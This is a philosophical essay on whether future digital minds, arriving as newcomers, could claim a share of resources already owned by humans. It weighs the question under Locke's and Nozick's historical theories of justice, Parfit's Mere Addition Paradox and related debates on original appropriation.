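# Do Newcomers Have a Claim on What Others Already Own? Historical Theories of Justice and the Arrival of Digital Minds

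## From equal moral status to equal shares, and the objection from history

On a historical theory of justice, whether people hold their property justly depends on how they came to have it. Someone who cleared unowned land, or bought a house from a willing seller, holds it justly on such a theory, however much or little the neighbours have. On rival theories, it depends on how people's shares compare, for example whether they are equal or match need or merit. The classic version of the historical view is John Locke's, from the seventeenth century, and the best-known modern version is Robert Nozick's, from 1974, both of which are about property among human beings.

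Digital minds would raise the same issue on a larger scale. A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer and has interests or agency that matter morally. According to *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), digital minds "remain, for now, largely hypothetical", and today's AI systems would matter morally only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are wrong, or if the systems meet the requirements of those theories in some non-obvious way. But software is easy to copy. If some future programs did matter as much as people do, they could come to outnumber people many times over, and they would be newcomers in a world where existing holders, nearly all of them human, already own most of what is worth owning.

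### The argument for equal shares

A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake and not only for its usefulness to others. An argument from equal status to equal shares runs like this:

1. Some digital minds have, or will have, the same moral status as human beings.
2. Beings with the same moral status have equal claims to the world's resources.
3. Existing humans hold nearly all of those resources, and the digital minds hold almost none.
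4. So existing humans must give up holdings until everyone's share is equal.

If 8 billion humans and 792 billion digital minds all received equal shares, humanity as a whole would keep 1% of the total. The 792 billion is only an illustration. With H humans and D digital minds, humans keep H/(H + D), so eight billion digital minds would reduce humanity's share to half, and eight trillion would reduce it to about 0.1%. How bad a 1% share would be depends on the size of the total. If digital labour made the economy a hundred times larger, 1% of it would equal everything humanity has now. But land does not grow in that way, and step 4 covers land too.

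Step 2 needs a defence, because the idea that two beings matter equally does not settle how much property each should have. One defence starts from John Rawls, who counted citizens as free and equal because they have two "moral powers", a sense of justice and the ability to form and pursue a view of what makes a life good. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that an AI system could have both powers without feeling anything. It would then be a person on Rawls's account, with a right to "equal consideration in the distribution of primary goods". Primary goods are the things citizens need whatever their aims, such as basic liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think present systems have the two powers, and they doubt the powers would emerge unless engineers set out to build them.

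If someone does build such a system, a society could add a requirement of sentience to Rawls's account, or drop the account. It could admit artificial persons on the terms that already apply to humans, which Howells-Whitaker and Lazar call Extend. Or it could accept that they are persons and work out afresh what the two kinds of person owe each other (Rethink). Extend leads most directly to step 2. Under it, Rawls's principles for distributing opportunities and resources would apply to artificial persons much as they apply to humans, with small adjustments, such as hardware upkeep in place of health care.

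Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively prefer Rethink. Rawls framed his principles for mortal, embodied beings of roughly equal power who depend on one another. An artificial person might split into any number of duplicates, merge them again, restore itself from a saved copy and live indefinitely. They argue that it would still have valid claims on society, but that the content of those claims would be different. This is also a problem for the worked example, because a rule that allocates shares per person requires a way to count persons.

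Even Extend does not quite lead to equal shares, because Rawls allowed some people to hold more if the worst off gained by it. But if the 792 billion newcomers were the worst-off group, humans could keep their larger holdings only to the extent that this helped the newcomers.

### Adding people, then equalising

The conclusion is disturbing partly because it comes about in two stages. Creating the digital minds need not take anything from anyone, but equalising afterwards takes a great deal. In *Reasons and Persons*, the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) built a well-known puzzle about human populations from the same two stages. He compares three possible worlds. World A contains one large group of people with very good lives. World A+ contains that group, just as well off, and a second group of the same size whose lives are worth living but less good. World B contains as many people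 as A+, all equally well off, but slightly worse off than the people in A.

Parfit called the step from A to A+ "mere addition", which occurs when extra people exist who have lives worth living, who affect no one else, and whose existence involves no social injustice. It is hard to believe that A+ is worse than A, since no one is worse off. It is also hard to deny that B is better than A+, since the worse-off half gain more than the better-off half lose. Yet most people think B is worse than A. These three beliefs cannot all be true, and Parfit called this the Mere Addition Paradox.

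We can apply the same stages to digital minds using invented numbers. Each of the 8 billion humans holds 100 units of resources, and 792 billion digital minds then come into existence, each with one unit that no human had owned. At this point, no human has lost anything. If the total of 1,592 billion units is then divided equally, everyone ends up with 1.99. Each digital mind gains slightly less than one unit, and each human loses about 98.

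Parfit considered the complaint that this sort of argument "involves a kind of trick" because it introduces the extra people as harmless to the original group, then ends with that group worse off. He answered by treating A+ as the state of the world in some past century, a state that never turned into B, and asking whether it would have been better if the second group had never lived. That works for a question about the value of outcomes, but it does not help a human holder who wants to know whether the second stage is coming. Parfit also stipulated that his two groups could not communicate, and that any change from A+ to a more equal world would come from natural events rather than deliberate redistribution. Humans and digital minds, by contrast, would share one economy, and a government would have to do the equalising.

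Someone who holds a historical theory of justice can accept the first stage but objects to the second. They can grant that the digital minds have good lives and equal status, and even that the equal world would be a better one. Parfit (1996), in *Acts and Outcomes*, accepts that bringing about the better outcome can be the morally worse choice, for instance when the act breaks a deontological constraint, a limit on what one may do to people even for the sake of a good result. He sees no such constraint in the choice between A and B, since nothing forbids people to have more than two children. But many deontological theories do forbid forced transfers of property, as Shulman and Bostrom (2020) note in passing in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*.

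Parfit kept his groups ignorant of each other to meet the third condition in the definition of mere addition, because an inequality that people knew about and could remove "might involve social injustice". Humans would know about their inequality with digital minds and could remove it. Whether the arrival of digital minds is a mere addition therefore depends on whether justice requires humans to share, which is the point in dispute. An egalitarian will say that the wrong begins as soon as the newcomers exist and humans keep everything, whereas on a historical theory there is no wrong until somebody takes something.

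### Nozick's entitlement theory

Nozick (1974) gives the fullest modern statement of that position in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, a book whose main conclusion is that a just state may do little more than protect people against force, theft and fraud and enforce their contracts. Its chapter on distributive justice sets out the entitlement theory, which has three principles. The principle of acquisition governs how a person comes to own something nobody owned, the principle of transfer governs how ownership passes from one person to another, as by sale or gift, and the principle of rectification governs what must happen when someone got a thing unjustly. Under this theory, a holding is just if it can be traced back through just transfers to a just acquisition, or if it results from rectifying an earlier wrong. A distribution is just when every holding in it is just, whatever the overall pattern.

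Nozick did not spell out the three principles, calling each a "complicated truth". *Nozick’s Libertarian Theory of Justice* (Vallentyne 2011) fairly says that he "sketches and motivates" a theory. A case from the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, shows why this matters. One man's rolling pin rolls downhill into the kitchen of another, who takes it for one he had lost. Nobody has acted unjustly, but surely the pin has not changed owners. The entry answers that a just transfer must be of a kind that confers title, so the absence of wrongdoing is not enough. Nozick relied on his readers' intuitions about which kinds of transfer confer title.

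On Nozick's view, a holder's title can stand against the needs of 792 billion others because persons are separate. A person may sensibly accept a painful operation now to avoid worse pain later, because the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. When one member of society loses and another gains, there is no larger person who comes out ahead. Nozick wrote that there are "only individual people", and that to use one for the benefit of others is simply to use that one. If this is right, the number of digital minds makes no difference at the second stage, so 792 billion of them have no better title to a human's house than one of them has.

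The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Nozick's argument here is too quick. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, need not believe that society is a super-person, only that a smaller loss is better than a larger one, whoever bears it. Nozick needs to claim both that one person's gain cannot outweigh another's loss and that whoever imposes the loss wrongs the person who bears it. The encyclopedia points out that he moved from the first claim to the second without noting that the second is a separate claim.

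He had a stronger argument against end-result or end-state principles, his terms for theories based only on the final division. The encyclopedia illustrates this argument with three people and three possible distributions of income.

| Distribution | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 31 |
| D2 | 4 | 22 | 13 | 39 |
| D3 | 20 | 8 | 8 | 36 |

Someone who wants the largest total picks D2. An egalitarian picks D1, and so does a follower of Rawls, because the lowest income is highest there. Suppose, however, that in D2, A is B's slave and C is the overseer. In D1, A is half freed and works under compulsion for one week in each month. In D3, A is free. Few people would still choose between the rows without considering this history, but an end-state principle cannot take it into account. The history here supports the claim of the person with the least, so a historical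 theory does not always favour the rich.

Patterned principles distribute by some measure, such as effort, need or usefulness. Nozick sometimes used "patterned" for end-state principles too, and in that wider sense equal shares are a pattern. To argue against all such principles, he asked readers to imagine a society with whatever distribution they think just. Wilt Chamberlain, a basketball star at the time, then plays a season, and a million fans each gladly pay 25 cents to watch him. Chamberlain ends up with $250,000 more, and the distribution no longer fits the pattern. Nozick asked how the new distribution could be unjust if the first was just and every fan was free to spend the 25 cents. Restoring the pattern would also mean taking back part of what the fans chose to give, which makes it doubtful that the original shares were ever really theirs.

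Rawls replied that his principles are meant to shape a society's basic institutions, including its tax system, and not to correct the distribution continually. People then acquire their holdings knowing that some part will go in tax, so taking 70% of Chamberlain's windfall breaks no promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers on Nozick's behalf that economic life keeps changing unpredictably, so the rules would have to keep changing too, and each change would upset expectations that the old rules had created. The arrival of several hundred billion new claimants would be an extreme case of such a change. This shows that redistribution has a drawback, but not that people own their pre-tax income outright, and the Chamberlain argument has force against Rawls only if they do.

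The argument is even weaker against newcomers. Everyone in Nozick's story had a fair share at the start, including the people who stayed at home. So he could reasonably ask how a deal between Chamberlain and a fan could give a third party a claim on their holdings that it didn't have before. A digital mind that begins to exist after the season can reply, as the people who stayed at home cannot, that it never received a share in the first distribution. The defence works against the newcomer only if the holders' titles were valid from the beginning against people who did not yet exist, so it depends entirely on the principle of acquisition.

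Nozick wrote that things come into the world already attached to people with entitlements over them. This may be roughly true of a chair or a film, but it is false of land and ore, which existed before anyone did. Cohen (1985), in *Nozick on Appropriation*, remarks that most of what people need to live is now private property, and he asks why the first privatisation was not "a theft of what rightly should be held in common".

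### Equal rights without equal holdings

The historical reply to the argument for equal shares is that equal moral status gives every person equal rights to acquire unowned things, to trade, and to be left alone, but no right to holdings equal to anyone else's.

On this view, the argument fails because "equal claims" in step 2 has two meanings. If it means equal rights of the kind just listed, step 2 is true but step 4 does not follow, because people with the same rights can end up with very different amounts of property, just as two citizens can have the same right to stand for parliament though only one gets the seat. If it means a right to equal amounts, step 4 does follow, but step 2 assumes what the argument is supposed to prove.

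The remaining rights are substantial. In Cohen's account, libertarianism begins from the thesis that each human being is the rightful owner of his own person and powers. A digital mind of equal status would have to own itself too, so no company could own it, run it against its will or keep what it earned. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists economic rights that the law might give digital beings, including the rights to receive wages, hold property, make contracts with people or other AIs, and sue humans who wrong them. An entitlement theorist who accepted step 1 could hardly refuse any of these. The objection is only to the further demand that existing holders hand over what they have.

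The reply protects whoever acquired something first by just means, whether or not they are human. If digital minds had settled an empty planet and humans arrived later, the same reasoning would protect the digital minds. The reply therefore differs from the view that people may favour their own species, and its defence of each holding is only as good as the history behind that holding.

Historical theories differ over what that history must contain. Locke held that a person comes to own unowned things by working on them, provided that "enough, and as good" remains for others. Nozick weakened this condition, requiring only that an acquisition leave no one worse off. Left-libertarians agree with Locke and Nozick that people own themselves, but they give everyone an equal claim to the value of natural resources, so a newcomer is owed something on arrival. Immanuel Kant held that a person could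 take first possession of unowned land, but that the title remained provisional until a common legal order secured everyone's rights.

These differences matter to a human holder. Under the left-libertarian view, the arithmetic of the 800 billion still applies to the value of land and minerals, but not to wages or the value labour has added. Under Nozick's view, it may not apply at all.

An existing holder's defence against any newcomer therefore raises two questions. Does the defence hold against this newcomer, given how the holder acquired the property and what the newcomer has lost or lacks because of it? And does the same reasoning also defeat claims that most people want to keep, such as an infant's claim to food and care, or a destitute adult's claim to help in a country where all the land is owned?

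## Arriving after the land is taken: Locke's commons

Suppose all land was once common, people came to own each field by working it, and a newcomer now finds no unowned field left. Whether the newcomer has a claim on what others own was already an old question when Locke wrote. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius and the English jurist John Selden had taught that people first held the world in common and created private property by agreeing to divide it. Selden held that the agreement also bound all later generations.

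Sir Robert Filmer, a royalist who traced all kingship and property back to Adam, thought this could not work. Pomona College's *Property background* (2016) reprints the main passages from his observations on Grotius. On the theory he was attacking, children share in the common world in their own right, not through their parents, so Filmer saw no reason why "the acts of the fathers should bind the sons". He also argued that a single dissenter would have made the division unjust, and that even if everyone had agreed, anyone alive today could change his mind and go back to taking what he pleased. Filmer thought this would end all property and government, and he concluded that the world had never been common.

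In *Observations upon Aristotle's Politiques* (1652), Filmer added that nobody could ever collect a people's consent, because its membership changes every minute as some die and others are born. A population of digital minds really could change that quickly if someone could copy them in seconds.

Filmer held that Adam owned the whole earth, and that his descendants could own things only by his grant or by inheritance from him. Locke, in the *Second Treatise* of 1689, replied that this would leave nobody with any property except "one universal Monarch". But he could not rely on the founding agreement, because Filmer had shown how easily a later generation could reject it. He therefore tried to explain how people could come to own parts of a common world "without any express Compact of all the Commoners". If he succeeded, the newcomer's lack of consent would not matter.

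### Labour and its limits

Locke's chapter on property starts from the premises that God gave the earth to mankind in common and that "every Man has a Property in his own Person", which includes his labour. Someone who takes a thing out of its natural state joins his labour to it. Nobody else has a right to that labour, so nobody else has a right to the thing. Locke's example is a man who lives on acorns he gathered under an oak. The acorns were surely his by the time he had digested them. Locke thinks they became his when he picked them up, because if that did not make them his, then carrying them home, boiling them or eating them could not either. The man did not ask all mankind for permission, and if he had needed it, he would have starved in the midst of plenty. In the same way, a man owns as much land as he tills, plants, improves and can use the product of.

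The idea of mixing labour with a thing is obscure. Nozick asked why someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea should gain the sea instead of losing the juice, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* lists this among the well-known problems with the argument. But Widerquist (2010), in *Lockean Theories of Property*, finds at least five possible justifications in Locke's chapter on property, among them that labour creates most of the value of what people own. Locke attributed nine tenths of the useful products of the earth to labour, and then raised the figure to ninety-nine hundredths. Many critics have remarked that this would at most entitle the labourer to the value he added, and the remaining tenth or hundredth would still be common.

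Locke held that a person may own only as much as he can use before it spoils, and that anything beyond that "is more than his share, and belongs to others". If the grass rots inside a man's fence, or his fruit perishes on the ground, anyone else may take the land. Locke also wrote that labour gives a title "at least where there is enough, and as good left in common for others". Nobody is injured when another man takes a long drink from a river, because a whole river of the same water remains. While enough and as good remains, the appropriator "does as good as take nothing at all", and Filmer's dissenter has no grounds for complaint.

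### Locke's answers when land runs short

The river comparison does not help a person who arrives after all the land has been taken. Locke made three other points that bear on that person's case.

Locke argued that enclosure increases what there is to share. He estimated that cultivated land yields ten times as much as waste land, so a man who lives on ten enclosed acres instead of roaming over a hundred "may truly be said, to give ninety acres to Mankind". He called this estimate very low and put the true ratio nearer a hundred to one. He pointed out that a king in America, rich in unimproved land, ate, lodged and dressed worse than a day labourer in England.

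Suppose a valley has 1,000 acres and a family living off the wild needs 100 of them, so the valley feeds ten families. Farming would let it feed a hundred families if it raised the yield tenfold, or a thousand if it raised the yield a hundredfold. That is a great gain, but the valley can still fill up. Starting from ten families, a population that doubled every generation would fill it in four generations at the lower yield and seven at the higher. Software that doubled in number every day would fill it in four days or a week. At the lower yield, a family that encloses ten acres can leave the other ninety to mankind. Once others have enclosed those too, latecomers benefit only through cheaper corn, and they need something to pay for it with.

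Locke also said that a family could still settle in "some in-land, vacant places of America" without harming anyone, and he thought the world had room for twice as many people. Several scholars whom Widerquist cites read these passages as a defence of colonisation, since people already lived on much of the land Locke called waste. Even taken at face value, the passages describe a world that was not yet full, and its population has since grown more than tenfold.

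Locke's remaining answer concerns money. He imagined an island with a hundred families, land for a hundred thousand times as many, and nothing durable and scarce enough to serve as money. Nobody there would have a reason to farm more than his family could consume. Gold changes this because a man can sell his surplus corn before it spoils and hoard the gold, which does not rot, without wasting anything. Since gold has value only because people agree to accept it, Locke concluded that they "have agreed to disproportionate and unequal Possession of the Earth".

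This is the weakest of the three answers because it brings back the consent Locke had tried to do without. Like Selden's first dividers, the first users of gold could not bind their descendants. Someone who arrives owning nothing and has to use money to buy food has not thereby accepted the distribution of land, since refusing would mean starving. Widerquist notes that critics doubt whether such tacit consent could be irrevocable, and that Locke explained how money frees owners from the spoilage limit but not how it could free them from the duty to leave enough for others.

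### Is "enough, and as good" a requirement?

Most readers have taken "enough, and as good" as a condition that every appropriation must meet. *Sufficiency and freedom in Locke's theory of property* (Layman, 2015) sets out the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's case against this reading. "You may keep it, at least where Q" naturally means that Q is enough to let you keep it, not that you may keep it only if Q holds. When Locke later asks whether a man may take as much as he likes, he answers with the spoilage limit alone, as though he had not discussed the question before. A strict requirement would also be hard to reconcile with Locke's view that each person's first duty is to preserve himself, since in a time of scarcity it could forbid a man to take what he needs to live.

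Layman, following John Sanders, raises a further difficulty about future people. If an appropriator must leave enough for every later generation as well as his own, he is permitted to take almost nothing. The earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, which is 1.9 hectares each for eight billion people, but about 186 square metres each, less than a tennis court, for 800 billion. If the later generations are programs, their number has no obvious upper limit.

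Locke repeatedly explains why appropriation in the early ages injured nobody, which counts against Waldron's reading, since Locke would have had little reason to do this if injury did not matter. He also wrote that no one may enclose part of an English common without the other commoners' consent, mainly because the law of the land keeps it common, but also because what remained "would not be as good to the rest". Matthew Kramer, whose argument Widerquist reports, doubts that leaving enough for others is even sufficient. If I shoot a rhinoceros and leave plenty for others to shoot, a neighbour who thinks the animals sacred and wants the whole herd left alone has still lost something.

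The latecomer's claim depends heavily on whether leaving enough for others is a sufficient or a necessary condition of ownership. If it is only sufficient, a holder who enclosed the last field and wasted nothing owns it outright, and a person with no land has at most a claim to charity. If it is necessary, the latecomer's claim depends on how much is "enough", and Widerquist distinguishes several strengths of the condition. The most demanding version, which fits Locke's example of the river, requires that others still have as much as they can use. Under that version, nobody in a crowded world could appropriate anything with a market price. A more moderate version requires that everyone have access to an equal share of the value of unimproved natural resources, which a government could arrange by taxing that value and paying out the revenue equally. Nozick's version is weaker still and requires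 only that the latecomer be no worse off than if nobody had appropriated anything.

With Locke's own fractions, holders would owe surprisingly little under the equal-share version. Eight billion humans might have 100 units of wealth each, and 792 billion digital minds none. If nature contributed a tenth of the value, 80 billion units would be divided among 800 billion persons, or 0.1 each, and every human would keep 90.1. If nature contributed a hundredth, every human would keep 99.01. But Locke took these fractions from a world with land to spare. He says that growing numbers, together with money, "made Land scarce, and so of some Value". Several hundred billion newcomers bidding for sites and sunlight would raise nature's share of the total value, and so increase what holders owed.

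Waldron seems to me to be right about the grammar of the sentence, but his reading helps the holder less than one might expect. Locke argues that other people cannot complain because they have lost nothing, and this reason no longer applies once the land runs out. On Waldron's reading an appropriation may still be valid at that point, but the holder needs another argument for it, and the remaining one is that he mixed his labour with the land. That argument has to explain why a man's work on a field should end the rights of people who would also like to use it.

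### Duties nobody agreed to

The most basic objection to Locke applies even if he was right about yields. When someone encloses a field, everyone else acquires a duty to keep off it that they never agreed to. Gibbard (1976) raised the modern form of this problem in *Natural property rights*. Wheeler (2009), in *Property Rights as Body Rights*, summarises him as arguing that everyone begins with an equal right to use the things in the world, and that nothing one person does to a thing can justify depriving the others of that right without their consent.

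Gibbard contrasted Locke's position with what he called hard libertarianism, the view that a person's rights can change only with that person's consent. According to Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2017), a productive farmer under this view would need everyone's consent to own his crops, and people who produce nothing, whether from laziness or disability, could demand a share of the harvest in return. Newcomers could make the same demand, because the farmer would need the consent of each new digital mind as well.

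Immanuel Kant had argued that "a unilateral will" cannot place others under an obligation they would not otherwise have. Only a will that unites everyone can do that, and it exists only where there is a common legal order. This objection is about authority, so a landholder cannot meet it by leaving enough for others or paying compensation. If fencing a field lets one person decide what another may do, the two do not seem to be moral equals. Locke cannot easily dismiss this objection, because he held that governments may rule only those who consent.

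An obvious reply is that people change one another's duties without consent all the time. A couple who have a child put everyone under a duty not to harm it, and someone who stands on a crowded beach puts others under a duty not to push through that spot. Van der Vossen (2015), in *Imposing Duties and Original Appropriation*, thinks this reply is too quick, since there are also duties that nobody can impose, such as a duty to read his papers. In his example of a harmless case, Andy has shaved his head and now lets his hair grow. Beth already had a duty not to touch Andy without his permission. By growing his hair, Andy changes a fact, and her old duty now applies to the hair too. Van der Vossen calls this altering a duty rather than creating one, and he agrees with the Kantians that no one among equals can create duties for others.

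Standing in a spot also only alters a duty, and it protects the occupant only while he stays there. To get from this to lasting ownership, van der Vossen proposes that everyone has a conditional natural right to own property, which he writes as R(O/P). Each person has all along a right that others respect him as owner of an object O on condition that he performs an appropriating act P, and everyone owes everyone else the matching conditional duty. He rejects the view, written P → R(O), that performing P creates a new right over O. On his account, enclosing a field fulfils the condition without creating a new right. Labour therefore has no special moral power and is just one of the acts that might satisfy the condition.

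Spafford (2020), in *Does Initial Appropriation Create New Obligations?*, replies that the hair is a bad parallel. When Andy had no hair, touching it without his permission was already forbidden, though impossible. The field is different because people could walk across it, and were permitted to, until somebody enclosed it. Sazonov (2024), in *The entrepreneurial theory of ownership*, also rejects van der Vossen's reply. He argues that growing hair does not reduce Beth's freedom, whereas appropriation at least seems to reduce the freedom of others. He thinks his own theory of property can answer this objection, however.

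The case of the occupied spot looks harder for Spafford, since Beth could move her hand through that space before Andy's hair was there. He answers that pushing through an occupied space is a different action from moving through an empty one, because different bodies take part in it. A landowner can't use the same reasoning to argue that crossing an owned field was always forbidden, and that enclosure only made it impossible to cross an unowned one. A walk across the field is physically the same before and after somebody claims the field, and only its permissibility has changed.

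People not yet born complicate this a little. A digital mind that begins to exist after the enclosure was never free to use the field, so its duties have not changed. Spafford has a version of the argument that covers this case, in which the mind has a duty it would not have had if the holder had left the field alone. The child and the man on the beach impose no comparable duty, because nobody was ever free to injure children and the man on the beach will eventually go home.

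The issue is therefore whether the conditional right exists, and van der Vossen defends it by the interests it serves. People need secure control of things to live and carry out their plans, and everyone gains from a society with property in it. Unanimous consent is impossible to get, and people in a failed state cannot wait for Kant's legal order before they have a right to their crops. I find this persuasive as a reason for letting people appropriate at all. But latecomers have the same interests as first arrivals, and van der Vossen accepts that owners therefore cannot use their rights to shut others out of ownership altogether, or successfully insist on them "against those who have nothing at all". He adds that a chance to acquire property by work or exchange may be enough to satisfy this condition. The reply does justify appropriation without consent, but it attaches a permanent condition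 to every title, so an owner who relies on it cannot dismiss a destitute newcomer's claim by appealing to history alone.

### Energy and hardware instead of farmland

A digital mind needs electricity and a machine to run on. Locke's argument about labour fits the machine better than it fits a field, because very little of a processor's value comes from the sand it was made from. A newcomer who demanded a share of existing processors would want, in Locke's phrase, "the benefit of another's Pains". That objection does not apply to the sites, minerals and sunlight that processors depend on, since nobody made those.

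Sazonov would dispute even that. On his theory, objects become resources only when someone judges them useful for a purpose, so the first person to see a use for a thing takes no existing resource from others. This argument has some force for whoever first saw what silicon could do, but much less for a company that buys up the next sunny plain when every competitor knows what the plain is good for.

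Locke's comparison between the enclosed world and the wild one strongly favours existing holders when the newcomer is a digital mind. His poorest commoner could at least gather acorns, but no program can run on unworked sand and sunlight. A digital mind owes its existence to things that other people dug up, built and own, so it can hardly claim that it would have done better in the original commons. Unclaimed sunlight beyond the earth might be open to it, as Locke thought land in America was open to newcomers, but existing holders own the rockets needed to reach it.

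The spoilage limit may help a digital mind more. Processing time spoils faster than fruit, because an idle hour on a machine can't be recovered, and neither can solar power that nobody uses or stores. By Locke's rule about rotting grass, a digital mind could claim what the owner was letting go to waste. The owner can defeat this claim by renting out the idle hours. The mind would then have to pay for them, which it could do only if someone hired it.

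That leaves a digital mind dependent on the owners of machines for every moment of its life, even if they treat it well. Layman argues that Locke would have seen this dependence as a wrong even though nobody had violated a right. On his reading, natural law aims at each person's independence from the arbitrary power of others as well as at food and shelter, and once private owners have taken everything, people have a duty to join a civil government that secures both. A digital mind could not claim a particular machine as its own on Locke's principles, but it could claim legal protection against being switched off at the owner's will.

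## The castaway and the last water hole: Nozick's proviso

Nozick weakened Locke's condition on appropriation in response to an argument that nobody could ever have acquired permanent property in anything. Unless he blocked that argument, an existing holder could not use his theory against a newcomer.

### From Z back to A

Nozick sets out an argument that if people cannot obey Locke's rule about leaving "enough and as good" now, they could not obey it even when land was plentiful. Suppose people claim plots one after another, beginning with A, and Z is the first to find too little left. Y broke the rule by taking the last plot, which worsened Z's position. But then X, who came just before Y, left Y with no plot that Y could take without breaking the rule. That worsened Y's position, so X broke the rule too. The same reasoning applies to W and "zips back" to A, who took a single field from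 an empty continent.

Nozick thought this argument was too quick, because Y's fence might harm Z in two ways. Z loses the chance to improve his position by appropriating something, and he may also lose the free use of something he used before. A stringent proviso counts both losses, but the weaker one Nozick adopted counts only the loss of free use. If Y encloses the last plot worth farming while Z can still fish, gather wood and graze a goat on what remains, Y's title is valid and the argument stops before it reaches X. Nozick admitted that crowding on the remaining land could still harm Z.

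This answer works only while something remains for Z to use. Cohen (1986), in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, points out that the weaker proviso, taken literally, would forbid turning all common land into private property if some people ended up with none. He adds that this has already happened in the kind of society Nozick defends. Nozick avoids the problem with a further clause that lets an appropriator compensate people for the loss. In Cohen's example, someone fences off a common beach and charges a dollar a day, but keeps it so clean that every visitor would rather pay for the new beach than have the old one free. None of the visitors is worse off, even though they have lost the liberty to use the beach without paying.

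Nozick believed that private property as a whole compensates people in this way. Resources reach those who can use them most productively, an inventor has to persuade only one backer, owners hold some things back for future buyers, and an unpopular worker can try another employer. He used these familiar points in favour of capitalism to argue that nobody has lost, not that a large total gain excuses one person's loss. Leaving even one person worse off without compensation violates the proviso.

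### Water holes, islands and medicines

Under Nozick's theory, a man may not appropriate the only water hole in a desert and charge what he likes for the water. If he owns one hole among many and a drought dries up all the others, he still may not charge what he likes, even though the drought is not his fault. Nozick adds in a note that the case would be different if the man's hole survived because he took special precautions. Similarly, the owner of the only island in an area may not order a shipwrecked castaway off it as a trespasser.

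In the drought case, a title that was good for years loses part of its force although nobody has done anything wrong. Nozick called this the "historical shadow" of the proviso, and it applies to every later title. Someone who may not appropriate all the drinkable water in the world may not buy it all either, even from sellers with sound titles. He imagined a buyer who makes secret bids to every owner at once, and each owner sells because he believes he can easily get more from the others. The original appropriations stay just, but combined with the later purchases they violate the proviso. So a holder cannot answer a newcomer merely by showing that he bought his land from someone who honestly cleared it. Nozick thought that a buyer would almost never acquire the whole supply, since the price of what remains rises as he buys.

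Nozick held that an island's owner never had the right to drive a castaway into the sea, because the rule by which things become property limits what owners acquire. The castaway's desperate need therefore doesn't outweigh any right of the owner's. An outweighed right would still leave what Nozick called a trace. Someone who smashes a shop window to reach a fire extinguisher, for example, may have done the right thing but still owes the shopkeeper a window. The island's owner has no similar complaint against the castaway.

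This matters for newcomers because it makes the castaway's claim depend on loss rather than need. In another note, Nozick denies that a right to life is a right to whatever one needs in order to live. A medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals may refuse to sell it except on his own terms, even to patients who will die without it. They can get the chemicals as easily as he did, and they would not have the drug if he had never made it. Someone who bought his entire stock could also refuse. The patient may be as desperate as the castaway, but only the castaway has lost access to something that would have existed without its owner.

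Nozick also discusses a case between these two. Someone finds a medicinal substance in a remote place and takes it all. Nobody is worse off at first, because nobody else would have found it. As the years pass, it becomes more likely that someone else would have found it, and Nozick suggests that the finder's rights might shrink, for example through a limit on leaving the substance to heirs. He also defends time limits on patents this way, as a rough estimate of how long independent discovery would have taken.

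### Doing without a proviso

Many right-libertarians think Nozick's proviso concedes too much. Vallentyne (2007), in *On Original Appropriation*, quotes an argument for their view from the philosopher Edward Feser. If A acts unjustly in taking an unowned resource, A must wrong somebody, say B. But A can wrong B only if B had a right to the resource, and B had none, because nobody owned it. Kinsella, in *Down With the Lockean Proviso*, argues similarly that only the owner of a piece of land has grounds to object to what others do with it.

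Vallentyne grants that nobody owned the resource and that A was free to use it, but an appropriator claims more than use. Suppose A waters a wild apple tree and leaves, B comes by and picks some apples, and A returns and drives B away by force. A is enforcing a right if A has come to own the tree, but is attacking someone who was free to pick if the tree is still unowned. We cannot settle which is true by pointing out that nobody owned the tree to begin with, because that describes the rights people started with, not what they must do to acquire new ones. It is compatible with a rule that gives the first claimant everything, a rule that includes a proviso, and even, as Vallentyne says, a rule that lets the king decide. This seems a complete answer to Feser's argument, though someone might still defend the first-claimant rule on other grounds.

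*Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Initial Acquisition* attempts such a defence, following the libertarian Jan Narveson. On this account, ownership consists of rights to act without interference, and interfering means interrupting something a person is already doing, so the first to arrive interferes with nobody. Someone who finds a cinema seat or a laundromat machine already taken may be annoyed but has no grounds for complaint. Likewise, a latecomer to a fully owned world finds only that some projects are closed to him. The essay admits that the case of two people in a desert, one of whom owns the only pond, is "a weak point in libertarian theory". It replies that such cases are unlikely in real life, and that we can still condemn the owner morally without forcing him to share.

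But the cinema seat is a poor analogy for the pond. People accept first come, first served in a cinema partly because the seat will be free again in two hours. A rule that lets the first comer keep the pond for ever, and leave it to his children, needs a better justification than the thirsty person's later arrival. The essay also reports an objection from Murray Rothbard, Anthony de Jasay and Hans-Hermann Hoppe that a proviso would rule out all acquisition, because every acquisition leaves others fewer chances to acquire. That is a good reason to drop the stringent proviso, as Nozick had already done.

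### Twelve bushels or sixty

Whether anyone is worse off depends on the baseline, the situation we compare with their present one. Nozick wrote that setting the baseline needed a more detailed investigation than he could give. But a few pages later he called it "so low", compared with what a society with private property produces, that the proviso would matter only in a catastrophe or on a desert island.

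We can see how low by putting numbers into an example of Cohen's. A and Z are alone in the world, and each gets 10 bushels of wheat a year from unowned land. If one of them organises the work of both, the land yields 120 bushels.

| Arrangement | A gets | Z gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody owns the land | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A owns it and hires Z | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Z owns it and hires A | 12 | 108 | 120 |
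| They share the output equally | 60 | 60 | 120 |

A claims all the land and offers Z 12 bushels to work on it. Z accepts, because the alternative is to starve. Nozick's proviso requires that Z get at least the 10 bushels that Z got from the commons, so A's offer satisfies it. It doesn't matter that Z would get 60 from equal sharing, or would have 108 if Z had claimed the land first. If A had offered only 9, adding one bushel would have been enough to satisfy the proviso.

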